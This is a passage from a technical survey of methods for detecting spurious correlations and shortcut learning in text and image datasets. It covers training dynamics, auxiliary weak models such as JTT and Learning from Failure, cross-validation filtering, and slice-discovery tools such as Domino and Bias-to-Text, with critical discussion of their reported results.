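In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali and colleagues (2023) look at where in the network a prediction forms as well as when. They use prediction depth, which earlier researchers introduced to measure difficulty. It is the smallest number of layers a network needs to classify an input. A low depth suggests that a simple property of the input was enough. They monitor prediction depth early in training to try to detect the spurious features that do harm.

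They argue that a correlation in the training data isn't enough to identify these features, because not all spurious features hurt generalisation. For example, if a network finds a bird's shape easier to learn than its background, the correlation with the background may have little effect. The dataset's statistics would be the same if the background were easier to learn, but the network's early behaviour could differ. Prediction depth is therefore better evidence of reliance than a word count. Low depth alone is still ambiguous, because some tasks are simple even without a spurious feature.

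### Training dynamics in pretrained language models

Most of these methods date from 2018 to 2021, but researchers still use them with pretrained models. *SOI Matters* (Vassef, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2025) sorts training examples into six categories by whether a model classified them correctly in each of ten epochs. In the table, 1 means correct and 0 means incorrect.

| Category | Example of a pattern |
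|---|---|
| Always correct | 1111111111 |
| Learned early (by epoch 5) | 0011111111 |
| Learned late | 0000000011 |
| Forgotten once, then recovered | 1101111111 |
| Forgotten at least twice | 0100010100 |
| Unlearned | 1000000000 |

Toneva and colleagues count one forgetting event both for an example that the model gets right once and never again and for one that it briefly forgets and then relearns. The categories separate these two patterns.

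Vassef and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and the multilingual model XLM-R on pairs of tasks, data sources or languages. They then trained the models further on examples that stayed in the same category whether the model learned one task or two, excluding those the model always got right. Results on outside test sets were mixed. The largest gain was 2.2 points, for sentiment in a model that had also learned entailment, but this brought its accuracy to only 64.9%, compared with 76.7% for a model trained on sentiment alone. The average change across all 18 comparisons was less than 0.1 points.

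Even the small gains may be overstated, because Vassef and colleagues chose this selection rule by comparing several rules on the outside test sets for the task pairs. They also didn't test whether any category contained more label-correlated features than another.

Their data maps aren't directly comparable with earlier ones because they define confidence as the average of the model's highest predicted probability, whichever label it belongs to. The hard example in the five-epoch table has a confidence of 0.05 under the original definition but 0.95 under this one, so it would appear among the easy examples on their maps.

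### One epoch, or none

A model that sees each example only once can't have a forgetting event, which requires two presentations of the same example. Variability across epochs is also zero, because there is only one value.

Swayamdipta and colleagues suggest getting around this by calculating confidence and variability over training steps instead of epochs, ignoring the first few steps while training stabilises. This would require saving the model at several points and running each saved version on the whole training set. With ten saved versions and a million examples, that means ten million extra predictions. Recording each prediction as the example comes up would take less computation, but the model would be better trained by the time it reached examples near the end of the epoch. A fair comparison would have to use examples from the same stretch of training, or several runs with the examples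 in different orders.

EL2N is easier to adapt because it needs only one early point in training. Its main drawback is that training must be repeated, since Paul and colleagues found that scores averaged over several networks worked better than scores from a single one. Repeating even the early part of a large language model's training ten times would take a lot of compute. Vassef and colleagues leave GPT-type models to future work.

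A benchmark used only for testing has no training record. The in-context version of PVI can still score each question, but it doesn't show how a model learned the answer. A builder could instead fine-tune a smaller model on the questions and record its progress. This would reveal patterns the smaller model can learn, but not whether a larger model uses them. The benchmark would also need to be fairly large. RoBERTa-large learned nothing from a random 1% of WinoGrande, or about 400 examples.

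## Auxiliary models built to take the shortcut

A network that learns a simple cue before it learns the task relies mostly on that cue early in training. Researchers can train an auxiliary model that never gets past this stage, then use its errors to sort the data. The model should classify shortcut-aligned examples correctly and misclassify shortcut-conflicting ones. In Waterbirds, for instance, a model that used only the background would label 95% of the training images correctly, and its 240 errors would be the 56 waterbirds on land and the 184 landbirds on water.

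Unlike the hypothesis-only classifier for SNLI, these models receive the whole input, so nobody has to name a cue in advance.

### Small models and small samples

One way to weaken a model is to make it small, as Dagaev and colleagues did with shallow image networks. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned TinyBERT, a pretrained language model with 4 million parameters, on MNLI. It reached 67% accuracy, compared with 84% for BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters. On HANS, where the two sentences always share most of their words, TinyBERT predicted entailment almost every time, so it was right about 99.8% of the entailed pairs and 0.4% of the others.

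Sanh and colleagues then sorted 1,000 training pairs that TinyBERT had got wrong with high confidence. It had wrongly predicted contradiction for 46% of them, and nearly all of those had a negation word in the hypothesis. It had wrongly predicted entailment for 51%, and most of those pairs shared at least five words. The two known cues could account for 86% of the errors. The evidence is stronger for negation than for overlap, because many long sentence pairs share five words and the researchers don't report how often ordinary pairs do. Although they had not set out to look for it, they also noticed while reading the errors that TinyBERT often predicted contradiction when the hypothesis contained a word like "dull" or "boring".

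They used TinyBERT to train BERT-base through a product of experts, which adds the two models' raw scores together. Suppose there are two labels and the main model scores the right label 5 points above the wrong one, which on its own means a probability of 99.3%. The gradient that raises this score equals one minus the combined model's probability for the right label. If the weak model also favors the right label by 5 points, the gradient is about 0.00005 and the main model learns almost nothing from the example. The gradient is 0.007 if the weak model scores the labels equally, and 0.5 if it favors the wrong label by 5 points. The main model therefore learns mostly from the weak model's confident mistakes.

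This raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed pairs in HANS from 26.7% to 56.4%, but lowered it on the entailed pairs from 98.1% to 81.1%. Average accuracy across the two halves rose by about 6 points, so much of the improvement on the non-entailed pairs came from predicting entailment less often.

An auxiliary model that is too accurate can also harm the main model. When Sanh and colleagues replaced TinyBERT with a 41-million-parameter auxiliary model, the main model scored 97% on the non-entailed half of HANS, 3% on the entailed half and only 28% on MNLI, which is worse than guessing. The larger auxiliary model got so many ordinary examples right that the main model had little but the exceptions to learn from.

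Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, limited the auxiliary model's training data instead of the model itself. They first added a digit representing a label to 30% of MNLI's hypotheses, and the digit matched the true label in 60% to 90% of those cases. Early in training, BERT scored 100% on test pairs with the right digit and close to 0% on pairs with a wrong one. This suggested that a full-sized model trained on only a few examples would rely on shortcuts and could therefore serve as the auxiliary model.

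One pass through 5,000 examples produced a model that gave most of its predictions a probability of around 40%, barely above the 33% of a random guess. Three passes through 2,000 examples produced a confident model. Confidence matters because the simplest of the training methods gives each example a weight of 1 − p, where p is the auxiliary model's probability for the recorded label. An aligned example with p = 0.4 would keep a weight of 0.6, while one with p = 0.95 would keep only 0.05 and have little effect on training.

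Utama and colleagues found that this method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 61.5% to 68.6%. A version that used a hand-built model of word overlap reached 69.2%, so knowing the cue in advance added only 0.6 points.

### Stopping early

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, used an ordinary model and ordinary training, but stopped before the model could memorise the exceptions. Their method (JTT) has four steps:

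1. Train a model on the whole dataset for a limited number of epochs.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Build a new training set in which each of these examples appears several times and every other example once.
4. Train the final model on the new set.

On Waterbirds, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% with ordinary training to 86.7%. Group DRO, which needs a background label for every training image, reached 91.4%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 47.2% for ordinary training, 81.1% for JTT and 88.9% for group DRO.

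The list of errors has to stay fixed. When Liu and colleagues updated it every 10 epochs with the final model's current errors, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 77.1%. Once a model begins to learn from the exceptions, it makes different mistakes, so its later errors reveal less about the original cue.

### A loss function that favours easy examples

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, changed the loss function so that the auxiliary model would keep following whatever it learned first. Ordinary training uses cross-entropy, which is −ln p, where p is the model's probability for the recorded label. They used generalised cross-entropy:

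GCE = (1 − p^q) / q

The constant q lies between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the formula turns into ordinary cross-entropy. For larger values, the gradient is

gradient of GCE = p^q × gradient of cross-entropy

With q = 0.7, the multiplier is 0.12 for an example with p = 0.05 and 0.99 for one with p = 0.99. The second example still has little effect on training, because its cross-entropy gradient is close to zero. The new loss reduces the influence of examples that the model gets badly wrong, which are the ones that would force it to learn features other than the cue.

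A second model trains at the same time on the same batches. It uses ordinary cross-entropy, with each example multiplied by a weight:

W = CE_B / (CE_B + CE_D)

CE_B and CE_D are the cross-entropies of the biased auxiliary model and the second, "debiased" model on that example. Suppose the image is a waterbird on land, and the biased model gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.05 while the debiased model gives it 0.6. The losses are 3.00 and 0.51, so the weight is 3.00/3.51, or 0.85. For a waterbird on water with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9, the losses are 0.010 and 0.105, and the weight is 0.09. When the two losses are equal, the weight is 0.5.

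Nam and colleagues tested the method on Colored MNIST, a version of the handwritten digits in which each digit usually has its own colour. When 99% of the training images had the usual colour, an ordinary model scored 50.3% on a test set where colour and digit were unrelated, and the debiased model scored 74.0%. Without the special loss, when the auxiliary model was trained on ordinary cross-entropy, the debiased model scored 49.9%, no better than the ordinary model. This auxiliary model had partly learned the digits and correctly classified about half of the images with an unusual colour, so its errors no longer separated the two kinds of image cleanly.

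### How many flagged examples break the correlation

A higher final accuracy doesn't show that the auxiliary model found the right examples. Liu and colleagues checked this using group labels that JTT doesn't use. For each dataset, they compared the examples that the first model misclassified with the group on which ordinary training does worst. In the first three datasets, these groups are waterbirds on land, blond men, and neutral pairs with a negation word. The last column below can be calculated from the other three.

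| Dataset | Worst group's share of training data | Worst group's share of flagged set (precision) | Share of worst group flagged (recall) | Training data flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% | about 5% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% | about 9% |
| MNLI | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% | about 30% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% | about 11% |

Recall is high, but precision is low. Of 100 flagged pairs from MNLI, about two would be neutral pairs with a negation word, compared with one in a random sample of 100. The flagged set also reflects the cue in another way, since contradictions with a negation word (the aligned group) appear in it at only about a fifth of their usual rate.

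Precision for a single group is a strict standard, because landbirds on water also break the correlation. Liu and colleagues report how over- or under-represented each group was among the errors, and combining those ratios with the group sizes gives a fuller picture of Waterbirds.

| Group | Share of training data | Share of flagged set | Share of group flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 19% | 88% |
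| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 27% | 37% |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 53% | 13% |
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 1–2% | 0.1% |

About 46% of the flagged images break the correlation, compared with 5% of the training set. But the first model flagged only about half of all the images that break it, and more than half of the images it flagged were ordinary pictures of waterbirds on water. Liu and colleagues suggest that it misclassified these pictures because waterbirds are the rarer label, so the model tends to predict "landbird" when its confidence is low. The same happened in CelebA, where blond hair is rare and roughly three-quarters of the flagged faces belonged to blond women.

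These aligned images were useful for training. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the flagged set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. It fell only to 86% when they replaced every flagged image with a random one from the same group. JTT seems to work mainly because it changes the group proportions, so its success is weak evidence that any particular flagged image is unusual.

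Figures from Utama and colleagues allow a similar check for text. They used a simple word-overlap model to divide MNLI's development set into an "easy" part that it classified correctly and a "hard" part that it misclassified, then tested ten auxiliary models on both. The auxiliary models were 79–85% accurate on the easy part and 56–59% on the hard part, so they misclassified only 41–44% of the pairs that the overlap model got wrong. For a split based on a hypothesis-only model, the accuracies were 72–77% and 48–50%. The gaps were consistent between runs, although one model failed to learn anything and had to be replaced. An auxiliary model fine-tuned from BERT evidently learns some inference along with the cues, even from 2,000 examples.

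Neither kind of check is possible when nobody knows the cue. Someone then has to read the flagged errors, or a program has to cluster them, as is common for images. Ravuru and Srivastava call model errors "an opaque proxy for group structure", and their own method produces rules in code partly to avoid this opacity.

### Wrong labels and missing exceptions

An auxiliary model's errors include both mislabelled examples and examples that conflict with the shortcut, and forgetting counts and the area under the margin have the same problem. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 examples has 100 conflicting examples and 200 mislabelled ones in which the cue matches the true label. A model that followed the cue perfectly would misclassify all 300, but only the 100 conflicting examples would be of interest.

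Finding conflicting examples is similar to finding mislabelled ones, and generalised cross-entropy has been used for both. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) points out that the loss was originally a remedy for noisy labels, because it lets a model fit clean examples quickly and memorise noisy ones slowly. Nam and colleagues use the same property to separate aligned examples from conflicting ones, but they give more weight to the conflicting examples, which the noisy-label method would ignore. Their formula partly limits the effect of wrong labels at first, because a wrong label that both models find equally hard gets a weight of only 0.5. Once the debiased model begins to memorise that label, the weight rises, as it does for a correctly labelled conflicting example such as a waterbird on land.

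The opposite problem arises when the data have no exceptions to the shortcut. Nam and colleagues state that their method assumes some conflicting examples exist. In their most extreme test, 0.5% of the Colored MNIST images had an unusual colour for their digit, and the debiased model's accuracy was 63.4%, compared with 85.4% when 5% did.

Sanh and colleagues saw the same decline when they added a digit to 20,000 MNLI hypotheses as an artificial cue. Product of experts helped when the digit matched the label in at least 60% of the examples, but its advantage shrank as the match approached 100% and the weak model ran out of mistakes. (The paper describes the digits in the evaluation set as random, but the weak model's accuracy there fell to 0%. Following random digits would have given about 33%, so the digits were probably always wrong.)

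If a cue has no exceptions, an auxiliary model that follows it makes no errors, and nothing in the training data distinguishes the cue from the task. A hypothesis-only model's success can still be a warning sign, because it is suspicious to anyone who knows that the task can't be done from half of the input.

### When the task is easier than the cue

Auxiliary models also miss a cue that is harder to learn than the task. Nam and colleagues demonstrated this with images in which colour and digit were correlated. They trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the colour, then tested both on images without the correlation.

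| Task | Correlated feature | Trained on correlated data | Trained on uncorrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the digit | colour | 50.3% | 96.4% |
| Name the colour | digit | 99.97% | 100% |

The correlation was equally strong in both cases, but only the first network relied on it, because colour is easier to learn than shape. Nam and colleagues call the first kind of correlation "malignant" and the second "benign". *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning* reports the same asymmetry in chest X-rays from two sources. A network trained to detect pneumonia quickly learned to recognise the source, while one trained to recognise the source showed almost no sign of learning about pneumonia.

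Like prediction depth, an auxiliary model therefore comes closer to measuring reliance than a word count does, since a word count would flag both correlations. However, it measures only its own reliance, and a larger model or one with different pretraining may learn other correlations easily.

An auxiliary model's errors also don't show that it failed to learn the real feature. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) trained an ordinary network on Waterbirds, and it reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.8%. Retraining only the last layer, on images in which bird and background were unrelated, raised this to 91.1%. The rest of the network had already represented the birds well, even though the network's predictions had relied on the background.

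### Deciding how weak the model should be

All of these methods require the user to choose how weak the auxiliary model should be. On Waterbirds, JTT worked well when the first model trained for 40 to 60 epochs and worse with much shorter or longer training. Liu and colleagues chose the number of epochs by measuring worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires group labels for that set. They also tried choosing the settings by average accuracy, which can be measured without group labels.

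| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |

All the figures are worst-group accuracies. Without group labels, both methods did worse than the ordinary models in the same study, which scored 72.6% and 47.2%, although those models were also tuned for the worst group. This matters for detection because someone who can label the groups in a validation set already knows what the cue is. The number of labels can be small, though, since JTT kept its accuracy with 119 labelled images for Waterbirds and 993 for CelebA.

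Utama and colleagues used a rule of thumb instead of group labels. They looked for a model that was 60–70% accurate on training examples it hadn't seen and gave more than 90% of its predictions a probability above 0.9. The rule suited their three language datasets, but it wouldn't transfer to Waterbirds, where following the background is right 95% of the time. The right accuracy depends on how strong the cue is, which is unknown when the search begins.

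The first model can also make too few errors to be useful. Ravuru and Srivastava left JTT out of their CivilComments comparison because the base model's error rate, about 3%, was too low. In Liu and colleagues' experiment on the same dataset, the first model misclassified about 11% of the training examples.

More recent evidence suggests that tuning is still a serious obstacle. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, April 2026) compared several ways of correcting image classifiers when data are scarce and the cue is very strong. It tested group DRO, retraining of the last layer, and three methods based on explanations of a model's decisions. It described JTT but didn't test it. The explanation-based methods generally did better, and the most consistent was one that adds altered images to the training data.

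Delzer and Bender kept the spurious correlation in the validation set, as it would be in practice, and found that having so few examples that conflicted with it made the choice of settings unreliable. They point out that earlier evaluations, including the one in *Just Train Twice*, often used validation sets with many conflicting examples, which makes tuning look easier than it is. Many of the methods also needed group labels, and an automated tool for producing these labels struggled with complex features and very small groups.

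### Scoring examples by cross-validation

Another approach is to ask how predictable each example is from the others. AFLite, which Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues described in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), turns each example into a list of numbers with a pretrained model, then repeats the following steps:

1. Choose a random part of the dataset and train a simple linear classifier on it.
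2. Use the classifier to predict the labels of the remaining examples.
3. After many such rounds, give each example a predictability score, the proportion of its held-out predictions that were correct.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores and start again with the rest.

If an example was held out in 40 rounds and the classifiers were right in 36 of them, its score is 0.9. An example they got right only twice in 40 rounds scores 0.05, and probably either conflicts with a cue or has a wrong label. Because a classifier never scores an example it trained on, memorisation can't raise the score.

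Dataset builders mostly use AFLite as a filter, as in WinoGrande, but its scores can also be used to detect artifacts. Their main weakness is that the classifier is more capable than it looks, because it builds on a pretrained model. A high score may therefore mean that the example contains an artifact or that the pretrained model captures its meaning. Filtering also doesn't guarantee a clean dataset, and Utama and colleagues warn that newly built datasets may still contain hidden patterns.

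In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown and colleagues apply cross-validation to benchmarks that have no training set. For questions about images or videos, they divide the test items into several parts, fine-tune a language model on the text of all but one part, and test it on the text of the remaining part. Repeating this for every part gives each item a score that reflects how easily the model could answer it from patterns in the other items. They also train a random forest, a simpler kind of classifier, on hand-chosen features of the questions, which helps show what features predict the answers.

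A high score can also come from general knowledge. A language model may answer that a refrigerator is taller than a toaster without having learned anything about the benchmark. Testing the same model before fine-tuning would help separate general knowledge from patterns in the benchmark, since only those patterns should make the model much better at the held-out items after fine-tuning.

Cross-validation can reveal a shortcut that has no exceptions. If the correct option were the longest one in every question, JTT would have no errors to collect, but the cross-validated scores would be high throughout the benchmark.

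## Finding spurious attributes in image datasets

Word counts work for text because sentences are already divided into words, but an image has no such units. A photograph of a duck on a lake is a grid of numbers, and no single number means "water". The same blue can appear in a lake, a sky and a parked car. To test whether water correlates with the label "waterbird", researchers first have to identify which images contain water.

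CelebA has labels for 40 attributes of each face, so a simple count shows that blond hair is correlated with gender. Most image collections have no such labels, and often nobody knows which attributes to look for. Methods for these collections therefore have to find and name a candidate attribute before they can measure its correlation with the class label. Most of these methods start from a trained classifier's mistakes.

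### Clustering the errors

A slice is a group of examples that share an attribute and on which a model does unusually badly. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma et al., 2022) gives the example of classifiers that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays partly from the presence of a chest drain, which doctors use to treat the condition. These classifiers often miss collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, who may still be waiting for treatment.

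Their method, also called Domino, looks for slices in three steps:

1. Convert each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. For photographs, Domino uses CLIP, a pair of networks that place images and text in the same space, so that a picture of a forest lies close to the word "forest".
2. Divide the images into clusters with similar embeddings, labels and predictions.
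3. Describe each cluster with the phrase that fits it best from a list of several thousand.

The second step fits a mixture model, which treats the dataset as a blend of several overlapping groups. It chooses the groups that maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(slice j) × P(zᵢ | slice j) × P(yᵢ | slice j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | slice j)^γ

Here zᵢ is the embedding of image i, yᵢ is its label and ŷᵢ is the classifier's prediction. The constant γ sets the weight of the labels and predictions relative to the image's appearance. Suppose that two slices both consist mostly of waterbirds, and that the classifier predicts "landbird" for 10% of the first and 80% of the second. If the classifier predicts "landbird" for a new waterbird image, that prediction multiplies the odds that the image belongs to the second slice rather than the first by 8 when γ = 1, and by about a billion when γ = 10. Raising γ therefore makes the errors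 within each slice more uniform but the images less alike.

To describe a slice, Domino averages its embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class. It then picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the result. Without the subtraction, Domino would probably pick "bird" for a slice of waterbirds on land.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, each with a known slice on which the model did badly. They built the settings from ImageNet (1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes), CelebA, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some settings a subclass was rare, in others it had many wrong labels, and in others the label was correlated with another attribute. They counted a slice as found if enough of the images Domino assigned to it really belonged to it.

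Domino found 36% of the slices, about 12 percentage points more than the best earlier method. For natural images, its top-ranked phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the type of slice. The right name was among its top ten phrases about half the time.

On slices with correlated attributes, however, the mixture model did worse than a baseline that grouped images using only their labels and predictions. This is probably because a classifier that relies on a cue tends to misclassify images that conflict with it, so the baseline already groups many of those images together. Someone still has to work out what the images in a group have in common.

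### Captioning the errors

Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, approach that problem with captions. Their method, Bias-to-Text, takes the images of one class that a classifier gets wrong, has a captioning model describe each of them, and extracts up to 20 common keywords from the captions. It then uses CLIP to score each keyword a:

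score(a) = average similarity of a to the misclassified images − average similarity of a to the correctly classified images

A keyword that describes both groups equally well scores close to zero. A positive score means that the keyword fits the errors better. (The published scores must be on a larger scale than the formula implies, probably multiplied by 100, because two averages of cosine similarity can't differ by more than 2.)

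The table shows some of the keywords for a classifier trained in the ordinary way on Waterbirds. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on each keyword's subgroup of images.

| Class | Keyword | Score | Subgroup accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | forest | 2.12 | 61.5% |
| Waterbird | woods | 1.94 | 62.5% |
| Waterbird | branch | 1.20 | 35.7% |
| Waterbird | species | −0.05 | 74.2% |
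| Waterbird | bird | −0.36 | 62.5% |
| Landbird | ocean | 3.41 | 44.4% |
| Landbird | beach | 2.83 | 74.7% |
| Landbird | water | 1.38 | 75.0% |
| Landbird | bird | −1.64 | 93.8% |

The high-scoring keywords name the background that conflicts with the usual one for the class, so a reader has to infer the spurious cue from the opposite of the keyword. For example, "forest" among misclassified waterbirds suggests that the classifier expects waterbirds to be on water. Similarly, the top keyword for misclassified blond people in CelebA is "man", which suggests that the classifier associates blond hair with women.

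Some of the subgroups may be very small. The 35.7% for "branch", for example, could be five correct answers out of 14. The keywords also vary between lists in the paper. In another table, "bamboo forest" is first on the waterbird list with a score of 3.61, but the longer list used for the rows above doesn't mention bamboo.

Kim and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the score and a measure of subgroup accuracy, but this is weaker support than it appears because both are calculated from the same CLIP similarities and the same classifier errors. Unlike the measure in the table, this one sorts images by their CLIP similarity to the keyword and checks whether the classifier gets the most similar ones wrong. The score compares the similarities of correctly and incorrectly classified images, so the two would agree closely even if CLIP matched the keyword to the wrong images.

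Better evidence comes from using the keywords in training. Kim and colleagues used CLIP and the keywords to sort the training images by background, then trained a new classifier with group DRO. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.7%, compared with 89.9% for group DRO with the true background labels and 62.6% for ordinary training. On CelebA, the figures were 90.4%, 90.0% and 47.7%. The sorting wasn't fully automatic. The researchers wrote prompts specific to each dataset and grouped the Waterbirds keywords under "land" and "water", which is easier for someone who already knows that the background is the spurious attribute.

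Waterbirds is also a favourable test because its validation set has the same balanced backgrounds as its test set. If the 1,199 validation images had the same proportions as the training set, only about 14 would show a waterbird on land, leaving few captions of that group to mine.

On larger datasets, Bias-to-Text found some less familiar patterns. Dollar Street contains photographs of household objects from countries with different incomes. The captioning model described some wardrobes from poorer homes as caves, and a classifier trained on ImageNet failed to recognise them. In ImageNet, "flower" was a keyword for images of ants that a classifier mistook for bees.

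The classifier in the ant experiment was CLIP, which matched the images to class names without training on ImageNet's labels. The errors therefore show that CLIP associates flowers with bees more than with ants. They don't show whether flowers are correlated with either label in ImageNet, although Kim and colleagues present the result as a bias in ImageNet.

### Comparing captions with labels

A dataset builder can look for spurious attributes without a classifier by captioning every training image and testing each word in the captions for correlation with the labels, as one would with a text dataset. The captions may contain errors.

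In the Waterbirds training set, waterbirds appear in 23.2% of all images but in 1,057 of the 1,241 images with a water background. If the word "water" appeared in the captions of all 1,241 images and no others, its z-statistic would be about 52. If it appeared in the captions of only a random 30% of them, z would still be about 28. The correlation can therefore be detected even if a captioning model leaves out the background most of the time.

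A scan of this kind can detect a cue that has no exceptions, which Bias-to-Text would miss because the cue produces no errors to caption. But the scan also lists cues that no model would use and words that are part of the task. "Duck" would probably score higher than "water", and someone would have to recognise that "duck" names the bird. Bias-to-Text gives a low score to a word that fits the whole class because the word also describes the correctly classified images.

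Both methods depend on the captions being accurate. If a captioning model has learned that ducks are usually on water, it may mention a lake that isn't there. This would make the correlation between ducks and water stronger in the captions than in the images.

*HiBug2* (2025) distinguishes methods that cluster images and then describe the clusters, like Domino, from those that first record each image's attributes and then search for combinations on which a model makes many errors. It takes the second approach, partly because CLIP's embeddings mix many properties, which makes it hard to cluster images by the attributes that matter for a given task. Recording attributes first also lets dataset builders test whether the recorded attributes correlate with the labels.

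### Ranking images by how strongly a cue appears

Captions record a cue as present or absent, but a lake can fill the picture or be barely visible behind a bird. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) use the internal features of a trained network to measure how strongly a cue is present. They chose an adversarially trained network, which had learned to classify images altered to fool it. Features in such networks tend to respond to patterns that people can recognise.

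For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, researchers selected the five features that contributed most to a neural network's score for that class. People then looked at the five images that activated each feature most strongly, along with heatmaps of the relevant areas, and judged whether the feature was part of the object. They marked 630 of the 5,000 combinations of class and feature as spurious, across 357 classes. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the class. For example, one feature responds to flowers, which are part of the object for "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly".

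The spuriosity of an image is then the average of its standardised activations on the spurious features of its class:

spuriosity = average over features of (activation − class mean) / class standard deviation

If a class has two spurious features, and an image's activation is three standard deviations above the class mean on one and one below it on the other, the image's spuriosity is the average, 1. Sorting otter images by spuriosity puts otters in water at one end and otters on land at the other.

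Wang and colleagues define the spurious gap as a model's accuracy on the ten validation images with the highest spuriosity in a class minus its accuracy on the ten with the lowest. They calculated it for 89 models. Averaged over the 357 classes, every model was 10 to 30 percentage points less accurate when the cues were absent.

The variance in the gaps was 3.1 times as large between classes as between models. When Wang and colleagues compared two models class by class, the average correlation between the models' gaps was 0.69, so one model's gaps would predict roughly half of the variance in another's. They conclude that these biases depend far more on the training data than on how a model is trained. If so, a builder could learn a lot about the cues that other models will use by examining just one.

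The correlation probably overstates how similarly the models rely on spurious cues, because all of them were tested on the same 20 images per class. With accuracy around 70%, the gap between ten high-spuriosity and ten low-spuriosity images has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. If the ten low-spuriosity images of a class are blurred or mislabelled, every model will do badly on them and show a larger gap, even if none uses the cue.

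In 15.7% of the classes the average gap was negative, so the models did better without the cue. For "car wheel", accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the images with the highest spuriosity. The cue was the body of a car, and an image that shows most of a car looks like it belongs to one of ImageNet's car classes. Many of these images have questionable labels. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the high-spuriosity images contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% of the low-spuriosity ones.

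Wang and colleagues also used the rankings to correct models by retraining only the last layer on the 100 images with the lowest spuriosity in each class. This reduced the average gap to below 5 points but lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random images per class did not close the gap. This suggests that the rankings identify images that matter to the models, whatever causes the gap in any single class.

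*SpurLens* (2025) looks for spurious cues in multimodal language models, which take both images and text as input. It reports a cue and a score for each model and type of object. For baby pacifiers, the cue was a teething toy in all five models, with scores from 40.0 to 75.3. For miniskirts, each model had a different cue (a jacket, a building, a belt, a streetlamp or grass), with scores from 4.0 to 32.7. The most important cue in one model may therefore not be the most important in another. The pacifier result needs a human check, because a teething toy looks a lot like a pacifier and the models may be confusing the two.

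### How many planted blind spots the tools find

Nobody has a complete list of the slices in a real dataset, so it is hard to tell how many a tool has missed. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) obtained a complete list for synthetic data by generating simple images of coloured shapes. They trained networks to detect squares, but mislabelled the training images that had certain combinations of properties. The networks learned to fail on exactly those combinations, which Plumb and colleagues call blind spots.

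They then ran four tools on 100 of these networks, each with one to three blind spots. They counted a group of images returned by a tool as a match for a blind spot if at least 80% of the group belonged to that blind spot. They counted the blind spot as found if its matching groups together contained at least 80% of its images. In a similar experiment with photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, they lowered both thresholds to 50%.

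| Tool | Blind spots found, shapes | Returned groups matching no blind spot, shapes | Blind spots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

PlaneSpot, Plumb and colleagues' own method, reduces the classifier's representation of each image to two dimensions, then clusters the images by that representation and the classifier's confidence. It found more blind spots than the other methods in both experiments, but still missed more than half of those in photographs, even with the looser thresholds.

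All four tools did worse when a network had more blind spots, often because they merged several into one group. Most also had more trouble with blind spots defined by many properties, and all four struggled when the definition included whether the square was above or below the centre of the image. Earlier tests had mostly used one blind spot per model, so they probably overstated how well the tools would work in practice.

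These figures are an imperfect guide to finding shortcuts, because a network that learns wrong labels for images of elephants with people is trained to fail on them, while a network that relies on a background has learned a rule that usually works. Plumb and colleagues leave open whether planted blind spots differ from natural ones.

The ranking of the tools also changes from study to study. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) compared its own method with three of these tools in 886 settings from a public benchmark by Eyuboglu and colleagues. Its own method usually ranked first by precision, followed by Domino, Spotlight and PlaneSpot, although Spotlight ranked above Domino for correlated attributes. In each of the three studies, the researchers' own new tool had the best overall results.

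More recent comparisons still give little information about what the tools miss. *GH-ESD* (2025), which extends slice discovery to tasks such as locating objects in an image, explains that researchers mainly report precision because recall depends heavily on how they match slices. One tool may return "birds on land" where another returns "birds in forests" and "birds on grass", and it isn't obvious how many slices each has found. A tool with high precision can still overlook an important cue.

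### From a group of pictures to a correct description

Even a group of images that clearly belong together can mislead. Plumb and colleagues describe a model that recognises 90% of zebras photographed with people. A tool that searches for errors could return only the other 10%, and anyone looking at that group would conclude that the model always fails when people are present.

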